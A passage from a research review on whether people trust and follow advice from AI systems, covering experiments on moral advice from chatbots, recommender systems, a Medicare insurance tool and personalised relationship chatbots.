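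Participants did not clearly favour the humans on either kind of question. Antoniou scored each person from −5 to 5 by subtracting the number of answers they marked incorrect from the number they marked correct. The average score was 0.26 higher for humans than for chatbots on the questions that needed judgment and 0.12 lower on the mathematical ones, but chance could explain both differences. On the mathematical questions, naming either source raised the score by about a point compared with naming none, so people seem to have given chatbots and economists similar authority.

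The experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate preference for humans on the judgment questions, so it can't rule one out. It also shows less about values than the word "subjective" might suggest. At least 70% of academic economists had agreed on the answer to each question, and participants could read the answers and think them through without having to decide whether a machine was right about them personally.

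The model applies quite well to a claim such as "you value security more than you admit." The user judges it mostly by their own sense of whether it is true. A user who feels certain will pay little attention to how well machines generally judge people, so if they are harder on a chatbot than on a friend who makes the same claim, dislike is the more likely reason. An unsure user will rely more on the machine's reputation. However, the model assumes that errors in the evidence are random, and people's ideas of themselves may be consistently flattering.

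### What this predicts for claims about a person's values

Few judgments seem to need personalisation more than a claim about what a particular person values. Qin and colleagues' framework therefore predicts that people will resist such claims, even if they come to see machines as excellent judges of character. When the need for personalisation was high, the average effect was about −0.4 whether or not the machine seemed capable. The estimate for capable machines is less secure, because it came from only 14 samples once outliers were removed.

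How personal a judgment seems also depends on whether someone is making it or is its subject. In an example from MIT Sloan, a recruiter sees ranking CVs as an impersonal task that AI does well, while the applicants see it as very personal. This may help explain the experiments on dating. People who predicted Julia's reaction to a stranger were in the recruiter's position. Someone looking for a partner is in the applicant's position, as is a user who hears a claim about their own values, so studies in which people judge strangers probably underestimate how much users resist such claims.

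The evidence on research methods suggests that this resistance will be smaller in real use. A person who asks a chatbot about a job offer usually sees only its answer, without a human's for comparison. The alternative is often a friend rather than an expert. The user also keeps the final decision, and *Descriptive Statistics* gives an average of −0.05 for machines with limited autonomy, compared with −0.28 for those with extensive autonomy. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues, in which most people reported following a chatbot's personal advice, is more consistent with this prediction than with a strong aversion to machines on personal matters.

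Still, following advice about a job is different from accepting a claim about one's values. Only 69 of the 440 effect sizes came from subjective tasks, where the average was −0.26, compared with −0.19 for objective ones. That difference could be due to chance, and it may be weak evidence about claims this personal. Participants in recent studies also responded more negatively to machines in their feelings than in their judgments of competence, so a user could think a chatbot's account of their values is competent and still resent it.

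The framework's prediction is less clear for a machine that has detailed information about the user. The coders rated how much personalisation each context needed, not how much a particular machine provides. So a chatbot with a record of years of conversations with the user would be in the same category as one with no record, because both are judging the same thing.

If uniqueness neglect explains the resistance on personal matters, people should accept a system that clearly takes account of the individual, as they did when Longoni and colleagues described a machine's medical care as personalised. But people may instead feel that personal matters require a human. MIT Sloan combines the two possibilities when it describes the need for personalisation as one for "human sensitivity or a personalized approach." A machine could learn to personalise its approach, but people who want human sensitivity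 may deny that any machine can have it.

The meta-analyses provide only weak evidence on this question. Valenzuela told Esade that people will respond more positively to AI that shows it can recognise their uniqueness. In her team's data, the average effect was −0.13 for such systems and −0.24 for the others. This difference fits her claim, but chance could explain it.

Film recommendations suggest that people may accept personalisation once they have experienced it. MIT Sloan lists them among the tasks where people resist AI, while Esade lists choosing films among those where people are comfortable with it. Both may be right if people prefer a human in an experiment but happily use a service that has learned their taste. When a chatbot tells a user that they value security more than they admit, the user has no such experience to draw on and cannot easily tell whether the chatbot inferred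 this from their words or would say the same to most people with a steady job.

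## Whether people who distrust machine advice on moral questions still follow it

A user could resent a chatbot's account of their values and still do what it recommends. Moral advice is the clearest test of this. Bigman and Gray found that people object strongly to machines making moral decisions, so stated distrust should predict behavior here if it does anywhere. Moral questions are also similar to questions about a person's values, because neither have agreed answers.

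### Lower trust in artificial moral advisers

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four preregistered studies that asked a total of 2,604 people in the UK about advisers who gave recommendations on moral dilemmas. In the two largest studies, some participants read that the advisers were human experts and others that they were AI systems, but the recommendations were the same.

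In one dilemma, a man hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar with several other people has to decide whether to smother his crying baby so that the soldiers do not find the others. A *utilitarian* adviser, who favours whatever does the most good overall, recommended killing the baby, while a *deontological* adviser, who holds that some acts are wrong even when they have good consequences, recommended against it.

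Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, were less willing to trust them on other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice. "Distrust" is a rather strong word for this, because participants tended to rate the AI above the midpoint of the seven-point scale.

Participants also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the adviser recommended killing one person as the means of saving others. Disagreement explained some of this drop in trust, since people trust advisers who share their opinions. But the drop remained after Myers and Everett controlled for whether each participant agreed with the advice. When the utilitarian advice was to help distant strangers instead of someone close, disagreement seemed to explain the whole drop.

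In the second study, participants penalized human advisers more than AI advisers for recommending a killing, perhaps because people already expected a machine to be utilitarian. In the last study, participants compared four advisers and guessed which was most likely to be an AI. Almost half (48.5%) picked the one who always recommended the sacrifice, about twice the 25% expected from random guessing.

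People who agreed with a human's advice on one moral problem tended to expect that they would agree with the adviser on a different one, but people who agreed with an AI's advice were less inclined to expect this. Myers and Everett suggest that people think good advice from a machine is more likely to be a fluke than good advice from a person.

These results do not show whether people follow the advice. In the two large studies, participants gave their opinion on each dilemma before they saw the recommendation, and the researchers did not ask again afterwards. Myers and Everett note that it is unclear whether people would use such advisers if they had a real choice.

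### Whether lower trust means less influence

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used dilemmas that people might really ask a chatbot about. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds that they could get $300 online.

In the first study, 189 participants considered six such dilemmas. For each, they read four sentences of advice recommending either the selfish ("egoistic") option or the altruistic one. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from Frederick Shields, who held a PhD in philosophy. All participants then marked what they thought should be done on a scale from −50 (egoistic) to 50 (altruistic).

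Participants who read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic than those who read altruistic advice. The effect did not clearly differ between the AI and the philosopher, yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, against 51.1 for the AI). They also rated him as more trustworthy than the AI when the advice was altruistic.

The study was too small to establish the apparent split between trust and influence. People rated the AI as only slightly less reliable than the philosopher. If its influence had been lower in the same proportion, it would have moved them only one or two points less. The margin of error on the difference in influence was about 11 points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a gap that small.

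Other research makes the result more believable. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI but still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice. Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, found no meaningful difference between the influence of human and AI advice across four studies. In one study, participants received both kinds of advice at once. When the two disagreed, participants went by what the advice recommended and how helpful it seemed, not by which adviser gave it.

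In both works, people responded more to deontological than to utilitarian advice about sacrificing someone. This fits Myers and Everett's finding that people distrusted utilitarian advisers more. Trust ratings may therefore predict which recommendations people will accept better than they predict whether people will accept them from a machine.

The second study by Landes and colleagues is a much stronger test because it gave people good reason for distrust. The researchers asked 490 people to help test an experimental assistant called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. Participants first judged a dilemma and then asked the assistant their own questions. Some received useful answers, while others received often absurd ones. When one participant asked how to handle a group project with idle teammates, the assistant recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three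 varieties of potted plants.

Everyone then returned to the original dilemma and read competent advice about it, which they believed the assistant had just written. The table shows how participants had rated the assistant's advice after asking it their own questions, and the average shifts in moral judgment implied by the researchers' statistical model. Ratings and judgments both ran from −50 to 50, and a positive shift is towards the altruistic option.

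| Assistant's earlier answers | Rated quality | Shift after altruistic advice | Shift after egoistic advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 38.0 | +6 | −18 |
| Useless | −33.4 | +11 | −18 |

The useless assistant moved people at least as much as the useful one. Allowing for chance, its poor record is unlikely to have reduced its influence by more than about a fifth. Egoistic advice had a larger effect than altruistic advice in both conditions, probably in part because people tend to start near the altruistic end of the scale in these dilemmas, which leaves them more room to move toward the egoistic end.

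This seems to contradict Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people abandoned a forecasting model after seeing it err. But their participants had to decide whether to rely on forecasts before seeing them, while the participants who used AdviceAI could read the advice and see that it was sensible. By the end of the study, those with the useless assistant had raised their average rating of its quality from −33.4 to 0.6, although they remained less willing to follow its advice than the other group. Past errors may therefore have more effect on whether people consult a machine again than on how much its advice influences them once they are reading it.

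### Deference and being convinced

Someone who changes their mind after reading advice may have been convinced, meaning that the reasons seemed good to them, or may have deferred. *Deference* means adopting a judgment because of who or what gave it, without weighing the reasons. For example, most people who believe that matter has more than four phases believe it because physicists say so.

Landes and colleagues distinguish deferring to someone's opinion from being persuaded by their reasons. In their example, a friend says that the mountain bike you want is a terrible idea. You might well ignore this, since the friend knows little about your taste in bikes. But if the friend points out that you only need to ride five flat, paved miles to work, you can see for yourself that the bike would be slow and uncomfortable. You could accept that reason even from someone you didn't trust at all. You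 might also change your mind partly because of the reason and partly because you respect the friend's opinion.

Deference is usually sensible on matters of fact, but many philosophers think it is inappropriate on moral questions. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor said so, even if the belief is true. One explanation, which Landes and colleagues take from the philosopher Alison Hills, is that someone who defers in this way fails to develop moral understanding. They can repeat the verdict on meat but cannot work out what it implies about eggs or leather. Other philosophers argue that the belief is not authentically the person's own, or that someone who merely repeats verdicts contributes less to their moral community.

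Some ethicists who support artificial moral advisers care mainly about whether people make good decisions, so they count it as a gain when someone chooses better by deferring to a superior adviser. They may be right when a mistake would badly hurt another person, who is unlikely to care how the decision-maker reached the correct answer.

Landes and colleagues also argue against deferring to language models in particular. A model produces text from statistical patterns, not out of concern for truth, so they think its endorsement should carry no weight, though a reader can still assess the reasons it gives. This argument is not decisive, since a thermometer has no concern for truth either, yet people rightly rely on it because they can check its readings. The greater difficulty is that people cannot check a moral adviser this way when they disagree about the correct answers.

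Their third study tested whether people were deferring to the assistant or being convinced by its reasons. After using the helpful version of the assistant, 663 people read its advice to take the egoistic option. Some read the advice from the earlier studies, which gave plausible reasons. Others read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma so that the advice was about as long. The rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

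Participants who received the bare recommendation moved about 7 points towards the egoistic option. Those who read the plausible reasons moved roughly 10 points, estimated from the two groups' combined average, but chance could explain the difference between the groups. The absurd reasons seem to have backfired, since participants who read them moved about 7 points towards the altruistic option. The researchers had not predicted this result, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

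Participants rated the advice with plausible reasons as better justified than the bare recommendation, and were more likely to say that it had made them rethink their answer. But there was no clear difference in how far they changed their answers.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people deferred to the assistant as long as nothing was obviously wrong with its answer. But participants may instead have been weighing reasons the assistant hadn't supplied. The main reason for selling the laptop online is the extra $100, and the restatement of the dilemma mentioned both prices, so even a recommendation without reasons might have led participants to take the extra money more seriously. A dilemma with an important consideration that few people think of for themselves would be a better test.

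Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl independently reached a similar result in a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people, published in 2026 as *Justification optional*. Participants considered a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. The advice they saw, which is shown in the 2025 preprint *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, came either with or without an argument. Some participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a human moral adviser. With either adviser, people accepted reasoned advice no more readily than unreasoned advice.

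If people defer to advice on moral questions, they do not seem to defer only to machines. Krügel and colleagues think chatbots could still make the problem worse, because advice on almost any question is so easy to get from them.

### Why trust and influence come apart

One explanation, from *Justification optional*, is that people follow moral advice from a source they say they trust less because the advice gives them an easy way to escape a dilemma. Someone who mainly wants to stop deliberating has little reason to examine the argument or the adviser. Wolff similarly describes advice as a shortcut that saves people the effort of thinking a moral decision through.

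Relief from a dilemma is a plausible explanation for choices about life and death, where neither option is bearable, but it is less convincing for the sale of a laptop. Wolff also found that people often changed their decisions when they received contrary advice afterward. Relief would not explain this, because they had already escaped the dilemma and the advice returned them to it. It also would not explain why absurd reasons pushed people away from the recommended option, since an absurd recommendation ends the deliberation as well as a sensible one does.

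Landes and colleagues propose that people judge each answer only by whether it seems good enough. They compare this to how people look over computer code or a routine email from a chatbot for obvious faults without checking whether it is correct. On this account, a machine's poor record does not matter if its present answer looks competent, and good reasons add little because people would have accepted the answer anyway. Park and colleagues mention related work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less.

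The account fits the results well, but this is partly because the researchers devised it after seeing them. It does not quite explain the apparent backfire, since an answer that fails the check should leave people's views unchanged, not push them in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to negative information than to positive, so an absurd defence of an option may count as evidence against it.

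Trust ratings and moral judgments may also be about different things. To rate how trustworthy an AI adviser is, people have to think about machines in general or about what this machine might recommend next time, but to decide what to do about the laptop, they only have to think about the laptop. This explanation fits the expectation that good advice from an AI is a fluke, because someone can consistently accept one answer while expecting the next to be worse. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI but did not rate his advice as any better.

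However, people's attitude to machines in general can't be the whole explanation. Participants who received useless answers from AdviceAI came to think poorly of that particular assistant, and it still influenced them. The best explanation probably combines the last two, with people judging each answer on its own, fairly leniently, and using their opinion of the adviser only when they are asked about the adviser.

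People may also misjudge what influences them. An earlier experiment, reported in *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice and that the advice influenced people's judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% of participants said the advice had not affected their answers.

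The researchers tested whether participants could tell how the advice had affected them by asking what they would have decided without it. They told the University of Southern Denmark that the answers still differed depending on which advice people had read. This should not happen if people can accurately imagine having read none. A person who says they would never take moral advice from a machine may therefore be sincere but wrong about what they will do.

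### Moral advice with the source hidden

If people rate moral advice lower because it comes from a machine, they should stop doing so when the source is hidden. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), people read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one. They guessed correctly more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. They showed no overall preference for the human justifications, and in especially difficult moral scenarios they preferred the model's.

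Participants were nevertheless less likely to agree with a justification if they believed a machine had written it, whether or not this was true. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as bias against AI. But the participants chose their own guesses, so they may have guessed "machine" because they disliked what they had read. The wording could also have affected both answers. Participants tended to disagree with justifications that weighed costs and benefits, and words such as "lives" and "save" influenced both their guesses and their agreement.

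Researchers avoid this problem when they assign the labels at random, as Landes and colleagues did in their first study. The label made no clear difference to how good participants thought the advice was. Landes and colleagues also cite research by Dillion and others in which people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. So people's lower trust in AI advisers does not seem to come from thinking their advice is worse. Highly rated advice can still be morally wrong, and people may be responding partly to how well it is written.

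### What would settle the question

Most participants in these experiments judged invented situations in which they had nothing at stake. Some may have moved the marker on the screen just because they assumed the researchers showed them the advice for a reason. The UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues used people's own problems, but it relied on self-reports and had no human advisers.

The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues came closer to testing this, with real money and human advisers. Trust again failed to predict behavior, but in the opposite way from the moral dilemmas. Participants trusted the AI more but did not clearly change their donations. Because neither adviser had a detectable effect, the experiment can't show whether people follow advisers they distrust.

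Maier and colleagues also mention two earlier experiments with real incentives, which had conflicting results. Leib and colleagues found that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. In Babin and Chauhan's economic games, people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it than after AI advice. The source of advice may therefore matter more when people have something to lose, but two experiments on different kinds of behaviour are too few to tell.

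A better experiment would follow people through several moral decisions in their own lives, such as whether to report a colleague or keep an inconvenient promise. For each decision, the researchers would randomly assign a human or an AI adviser, record how much the person trusted that adviser, and then find out what the person did, preferably without relying only on the person's own account. Giving people advice known to be bad would be wrong, but when both options are defensible, the researchers could randomly choose which one the adviser favours.

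The advice would also have to come from a live conversation. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT how to divide the prize, it allocated everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested donating less than half of the prize on average. Most of the experiments on moral dilemmas used a fixed paragraph of advice, which may differ greatly from what the same model would tell a person who had already said what they wanted to do.

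Following the same people over time would also help to separate the explanations. If people take advice mainly for relief, it should influence them most on the decisions they find hardest. If they accept whatever seems good enough, a run of bad answers should make them little warier of the next plausible one. A general attitude to machines might instead show up in whether people choose to consult the AI again once the researchers stop assigning advisers.

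## Whether a machine that knows a person is trusted more

In most of the experiments on moral dilemmas, everyone in a group read the same advice. But the right advice about a person's own life may depend on who is asking. If uniqueness neglect makes people refuse such advice from a machine, they should become more willing to listen when they see that it has information about them. They might still prefer a human who knows them, however, or dislike a machine having so much information about them.

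### Predicting which jokes people will find funny

Predictions of taste are easy to test, because each person can say whether the prediction was right. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared computer and human predictions of which jokes a person would find funny. This task should favour humans, because a friend understands the jokes and has often seen what makes the person laugh.

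Many recommender systems use *collaborative filtering*, which finds people whose past ratings resemble the user's and recommends what those people liked. Suppose a user enjoys three jokes about lawyers and dislikes two puns. The system looks up how earlier users with similar ratings responded to a sixth joke, and it needs no information about why the joke is funny.

*It's No Joke* (Gerdeman, 2020) describes a test with 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. Most participants (71%) had known each other for more than five years. The algorithm was right 61% of the time about which jokes people found funniest, compared with 57% for the humans. According to Yeomans and colleagues, the algorithm did better than strangers, friends and family members.

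A gap of four percentage points is small, so someone who asked a spouse instead of the computer would lose little accuracy. Surprisingly, though, years of acquaintance did not put the humans ahead. But a system can be more accurate without modelling the individual any better. One that recommended only the most popular jokes might also beat a spouse who overestimated how unusual their partner's sense of humour was.

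People were still reluctant to rely on the recommender. Yeomans and colleagues attribute part of this reluctance to a belief that human recommendations are easier to understand, and conclude that a recommender has to be both accurate and understood. The belief may be wrong, since Cadario and colleagues found that patients overestimate how well they understand their doctors' decisions. But it is a natural belief, because it is easier to imagine a friend thinking "she laughed at something like this last week" than to imagine comparing thousands of ratings.

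Explaining how a system works should therefore reduce people's reluctance to use it, but only the part that comes from not understanding it. In the bicycle rental experiment by Bohlen and colleagues, charts showing how a model worked made little difference to how many people used it. People may care more about the reasons for a judgment when it is about them than when it is about bicycles.

### Similar people or similar items

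Many companies give a short explanation with each recommendation. Their systems often combine information about similar customers and similar products, so a company can truthfully base its explanation on either. Gai and Klesse (2019), in *Making Recommendations More Effective Through Framings*, tested which explanation attracts more clicks. They expected "People who like this also like..." to attract more clicks than "Similar to this," because it suggests that the system has matched the user's taste with other people's.

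Two field experiments took place with a media company that publishes articles about social science on the Chinese app WeChat. Each day, the company ended its main article with links to two older articles, each with a different type of description. In a third experiment, 403 Americans looked at 50 paintings online. When they marked a painting as liked, a button offered them another with one of the two descriptions.

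The table shows how often people followed the recommendation.

| Experiment | Similar people | Similar items |
|---|---|---|
| First set of articles | 0.72% | 0.51% |
| Second set of articles | 1.25% | 1.06% |
| Paintings | 46.6% | 43.2% |

In the first experiment, mentioning similar people attracted about two more clicks for every thousand people who read the main article. The second result is less certain because it depends on adjusting for the year the articles appeared and on leaving out one unusually popular article. When the researchers included that article, the advantage disappeared.

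In the experiment with paintings, the description that mentioned similar people raised the click rate by about 8 percentage points among people who never visited art museums, but made no clear difference among those who visited often or very often. Gai and Klesse had predicted this, because people with more experience of a subject tend to see their own taste as unusual. In further experiments with books, mentioning other customers became a disadvantage when those customers were visibly of a different age or gender.

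People therefore seem to welcome a comparison with others only if they think those others are like them. This fits uniqueness neglect, and it suggests that such comparisons will persuade few people about their own values, because most people have much more experience of what matters to them than of paintings. A user told that "people who answered as you did value security" could easily reply that those people are different. Clicking on a link also takes almost no effort, so these experiments measure curiosity more than trust.

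### Watching recommended films

A better test of whether people accept a prediction about their taste is whether they watch a film because of it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran such a test on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that predicts how much each user will like a film. For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films the site would most strongly recommend and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films only from the first group. The researchers asked users what they expected of some films in the first and second groups, which reminded users that those films existed. They asked nothing about films in the third group.

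Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group. Asking users about a film raised this share by about 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised the share by 1.8 points, to about 3%. Recommendations also moved users who had been very unsure about a film's quality towards the site's prediction, but had little effect on those who already had a firm opinion.

The recommendations worked partly by making films easier to look up, not just through trust. Users visited the information pages of recommended films much more often. They had also chosen to join a film recommendation website, and nobody offered them a friend's suggestions as an alternative. Even so, the results suggest one reason people might accept film recommendations more easily than claims about their values. People usually have firm opinions about what matters to them, but often not about a film they haven't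 seen.

### Choosing drug insurance

Choosing insurance is more serious than choosing a film, because a poor plan can cost hundreds of dollars a year. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, studied older Americans choosing prescription drug insurance under Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Private companies sell these plans, and people can change plan once a year. The participants all lived in California, where they could choose from 22 plans at the end of 2016.

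The researchers randomly assigned 1,185 patients of a large medical group to one of three versions of a website:

- **Control:** links to public sources of help, such as the government's plan finder.
- **Personal information:** a tool that imported the patient's list of prescribed drugs, estimated what each plan would cost that patient, and showed the plan's official quality rating in stars.
- **Personal information and a score:** the same tool, with a score out of 100 for each plan and the label "recommended for you" on the top three.

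Both versions of the tool listed the plans in the same order, so only the scores and labels differed. The table shows the estimated results for everyone assigned to each version, whether or not they logged in.

| Outcome | Control | Personal information | Personal information and a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched plan | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Very satisfied with how they chose | 39% | 45% | 47% |
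| Chose one of the three highest-scoring plans | 39% | 44% | 45% |

Personal information on its own had no clear effect on any of these outcomes. People who were also given the score were 8 percentage points more likely to switch plans than the control group, and their choices reduced their expected costs by $94 more on average. They also spent longer on the decision, so they were not simply letting the tool decide for them.

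This result counts against the idea that people want a machine to know them. The personal part of the tool was the drug list and the cost estimates. The score added nothing about the patient, since it only combined the cost and the star rating, which were already on the screen. People seem to have responded more to a clear verdict than to evidence of personal knowledge. But they were hardly more likely to choose a top-scoring plan when they could see the scores, so the verdict may have encouraged them to shop around without making them follow it. The difference in plan switching between the two versions was also only marginally significant.

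Bundorf and colleagues argue that the score changed how people valued the features of a plan. A simplified version of their model, which leaves out the insurer's brand, is:

value of a plan = (value of one star × number of stars) − expected cost

People who saw only personal information chose as if an extra star were worth an estimated $740. For those who also saw the score, the estimate was $483, or $257 less. Suppose one plan costs $1,000 and has three stars, while another costs $1,600 and has four. The extra star costs $600, so someone who values a star at $740 should choose the four-star plan, while someone who values it at $483 should choose the three-star plan.

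If this is right, the algorithm moved people towards its designers' view of how much quality is worth, rather than only helping them get what they already wanted. A simpler explanation is that a score that rewards low cost makes cheap plans stand out, and people may have chosen them for that reason without changing their minds about quality.

The label "recommended for you" was only partly accurate, because the tool had each patient's prescriptions but no information about how much the patient disliked risk or whether they trusted a particular insurer. The researchers note that a designer could fill such gaps by training the algorithm on the choices of similar customers, but it would then also learn those customers' mistakes.

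### Who used the insurance tool

The people who chose to use the tool differed from those who did not. Only 4% of the 29,451 patients invited enrolled, and those who did were younger, had higher incomes, were more often white and made more use of online medical records. About 80% of the people who could use the tool logged in. Even without the tool, those who logged in would have been about 17 percentage points more likely to switch plans than those who never did.

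Bundorf and colleagues also used the trial to predict how the tool would have affected invited patients who did not take part. They estimated that it would have increased switching by 3 to 4 percentage points more in this group than among participants. The people who took part seem to have been those the tool would influence least. This prediction is uncertain because the trial was too small to show that the tool affected some kinds of people more than others.

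People who use chatbots for personal advice may also be unusual, because those who are willing to tell a machine about their relationships are probably less bothered than others by what it knows about them.

### Five days of relationship advice

A chatbot can use much more personal information than a list of prescriptions provides. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included what makes a good relationship, a time when someone had hurt them, and a difficult conversation they needed to have.

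Everyone first completed a long questionnaire about their personality, values, politics, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the chatbot:

- **Control:** it began each day with no information about the participant.
- **Memory:** it received a summary of the participant's earlier conversations.
- **Survey:** it received a plain-English summary of the participant's questionnaire answers.

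Participants did not know which version of the chatbot they had. At the end of the trial, those with the memory and survey versions agreed more strongly than the control group that the chatbot seemed to know them and tailored its answers to them. Their average ratings were 0.80 and 0.94 points higher, respectively, on a seven-point scale.

The three groups rated the chatbot similarly for competence, usefulness and appropriateness, and felt similarly close to it. Ratings of competence, usefulness and closeness rose in all the groups over the five days, so people's opinions depended more on repeated use than on personalisation.

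Participants were also less willing at first to follow advice from the personalised versions. After each conversation, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they would act on that day's advice, a measure of intention rather than behaviour. Compared with the control version, the average rating on the first day was 0.34 points lower with the memory version (*d* = −0.35) and 0.39 points lower with the survey version (*d* = −0.41).

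These values of *d* look larger than they would in most of the studies described earlier, because the researchers divided the differences by only the variation left after allowing for some people always being more willing to take advice than others. Including that variation would give roughly −0.23 and −0.26, which are noticeable but fairly small.

Willingness to act on the advice rose over the five days in every group. The rise was faster with the survey version, and by the last day its gap with the control had shrunk to about 0.2 points. The memory version did not clearly catch up. The topics may explain part of the general rise, because everyone seems to have discussed them in the same order. On the first day, people made a "blueprint" for a future relationship, which leaves little to act on, and on the last day they planned a specific conversation.

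The researchers did not preregister this measure of advice uptake as an outcome or correct for the number of such comparisons they made. The first-day differences are probably too large to be due to chance, but the evidence that the survey version caught up is much weaker.

### Whether visible knowledge provokes resistance

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the low ratings on the first day may reflect *reactance*, the tendency to resist what feels intrusive or controlling. People might accept a remark about how much they value security from an old friend but resent it from a stranger who had read their file. If so, showing people that a machine knows them could make them less willing to listen, at least until they get used to it.

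The trial provides little support for this explanation, because the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day. It had no summary of earlier conversations and no questionnaire answers. It did have the same general instructions on personalisation as the survey version, as the researchers point out in a footnote. Comparing the two versions with the control gives a rough estimate of what the knowledge itself contributed:

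instructions and knowledge (survey version) = −0.39

instructions alone (memory version) = −0.34

knowledge alone = −0.39 − (−0.34) = −0.05

An effect of 0.05 points is too small to distinguish from zero in this trial, so the instructions explain the drop better than the knowledge does.

The instructions told the chatbot that it had the user's personal context and that very few of its answers should be generic. On the first day the memory version did not have that context, so the instructions may have led it to give oddly specific advice. They also told both personalised versions to match the user's tone and avoid dramatic language, a rule that does not appear in the published instructions for the control version. Perhaps calmer advice seemed less worth acting on, but the trial cannot show which instruction mattered.

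Participants' other answers also count against reactance. On the first day, they rated the personalised versions as no less appropriate than the control version. After the fifth day, they did not find the personalised versions creepier or clearly regret sharing information with them. The researchers asked these last questions only then, so some early discomfort could have faded. But people who feel intruded upon would probably reveal less, and the number of personal details participants shared rose fastest with the memory version.

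People could still resist a chatbot that openly shows what it knows about them. The researchers told the personalised versions to keep their knowledge in the background. For example, the chatbot was to describe a library as "a good, quiet spot to study" without mentioning that the user liked quiet places. They also told it to use only what participants had said and not to speculate about them. A chatbot that tells a user "you have mentioned the rent three times, so security must matter to you" reveals what it has recorded and draws a conclusion the user never stated, both of which the researchers had told their chatbot to avoid.

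### Reliance on the chatbot and on other people

The researchers also tested whether people would rely too heavily on a chatbot that knew them. After the last conversation, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI assistant. Half of the assistant's 20 suggestions were meant to be impossible, such as slicing bread. People who had used the personalised versions accepted about as many of these as the control group did.

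This is weak evidence that personalisation is harmless. Some of the supposedly impossible uses are debatable, since a magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle. More importantly, accepting a bad idea about paperclips is not much like accepting a bad judgment about one's marriage. People have no personal stake in paperclips, and what the assistant knew about each participant was irrelevant to the task.

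After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert such as a therapist. On a seven-point scale, the control group rated their comfort with the chatbot 0.62 points higher than with a friend and 0.66 points higher than with an expert, after adjusting for their earlier answers. Personalisation did not clearly increase comfort with the chatbot.

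These figures probably exaggerate the change in people's attitudes. Before the trial, the question was about AI chatbots in general, but afterwards it was about the one participants had used for five days. The human advisers were imaginary both times. Someone might feel comfortable with a familiar chatbot without becoming more comfortable with AI as a whole.

Akbulut and colleagues report that people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking humans for advice, while those in the survey group remained as comfortable with friends and experts as before. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, while one that remembers yesterday's conversation seems more like a friend and so replaces one more easily. People in the memory and survey groups were also less inclined than the control group to say that seeking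 advice from chatbots was acceptable.

### Why two trials of personalised chatbots disagree

In the trial of GPT-4o by Luettgau and colleagues, personalisation slightly increased the share of people who said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The two results point in opposite directions, but the trials measured different things. In this trial, people reported two to three weeks after the conversation whether they had acted, while in the other they said minutes afterwards whether they would. People may feel unenthusiastic about advice and later find that it suits their circumstances, or fully intend to act and then forget.

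Differences in how long people used the chatbots do not easily explain the disagreement. Participants in the GPT-4o trial had only one conversation, so they had no chance to get used to a personalised chatbot. If personalisation generally puts people off at first, it should have put them off too, although that reaction could have faded before the researchers asked what they had done.

The instructions are a more likely explanation, since the memory version shows that they can make people less willing to act even when the chatbot has no information about the user. The topic of the advice may also matter. Many people in the GPT-4o trial discussed their health or career, where knowing someone's age or job can make advice more practical. Relationship advice also depends on the other person, and a questionnaire about the user contains little about that person. Chance could also explain part of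 the disagreement, because the benefit of personalisation in the GPT-4o trial may have been close to zero.

A better experiment would separate the instructions, the knowledge and its visibility. Researchers could randomly assign people with a real decision to make to one of five versions of the same chatbot:

| Version | Told to personalise its answers | Information it receives | Mentions that information openly |
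|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | None | No |
| Instructions only | Yes | None | No |
| Hidden knowledge | Yes | The user's own | No |
| Wrong person | Yes | Another participant's | No |
| Visible knowledge | Yes | The user's own | Yes |

If the instructions put people off, the second version should do worse than the first. If accurate knowledge makes people more likely to accept advice, the version with hidden knowledge should do better than the one with information about the wrong person. If people resist advice when the knowledge behind it is visible, the last version should do worse than the one that hides the same knowledge. The researchers would need to ask people right after the conversation what they intended to do, then check several weeks later what they had done.

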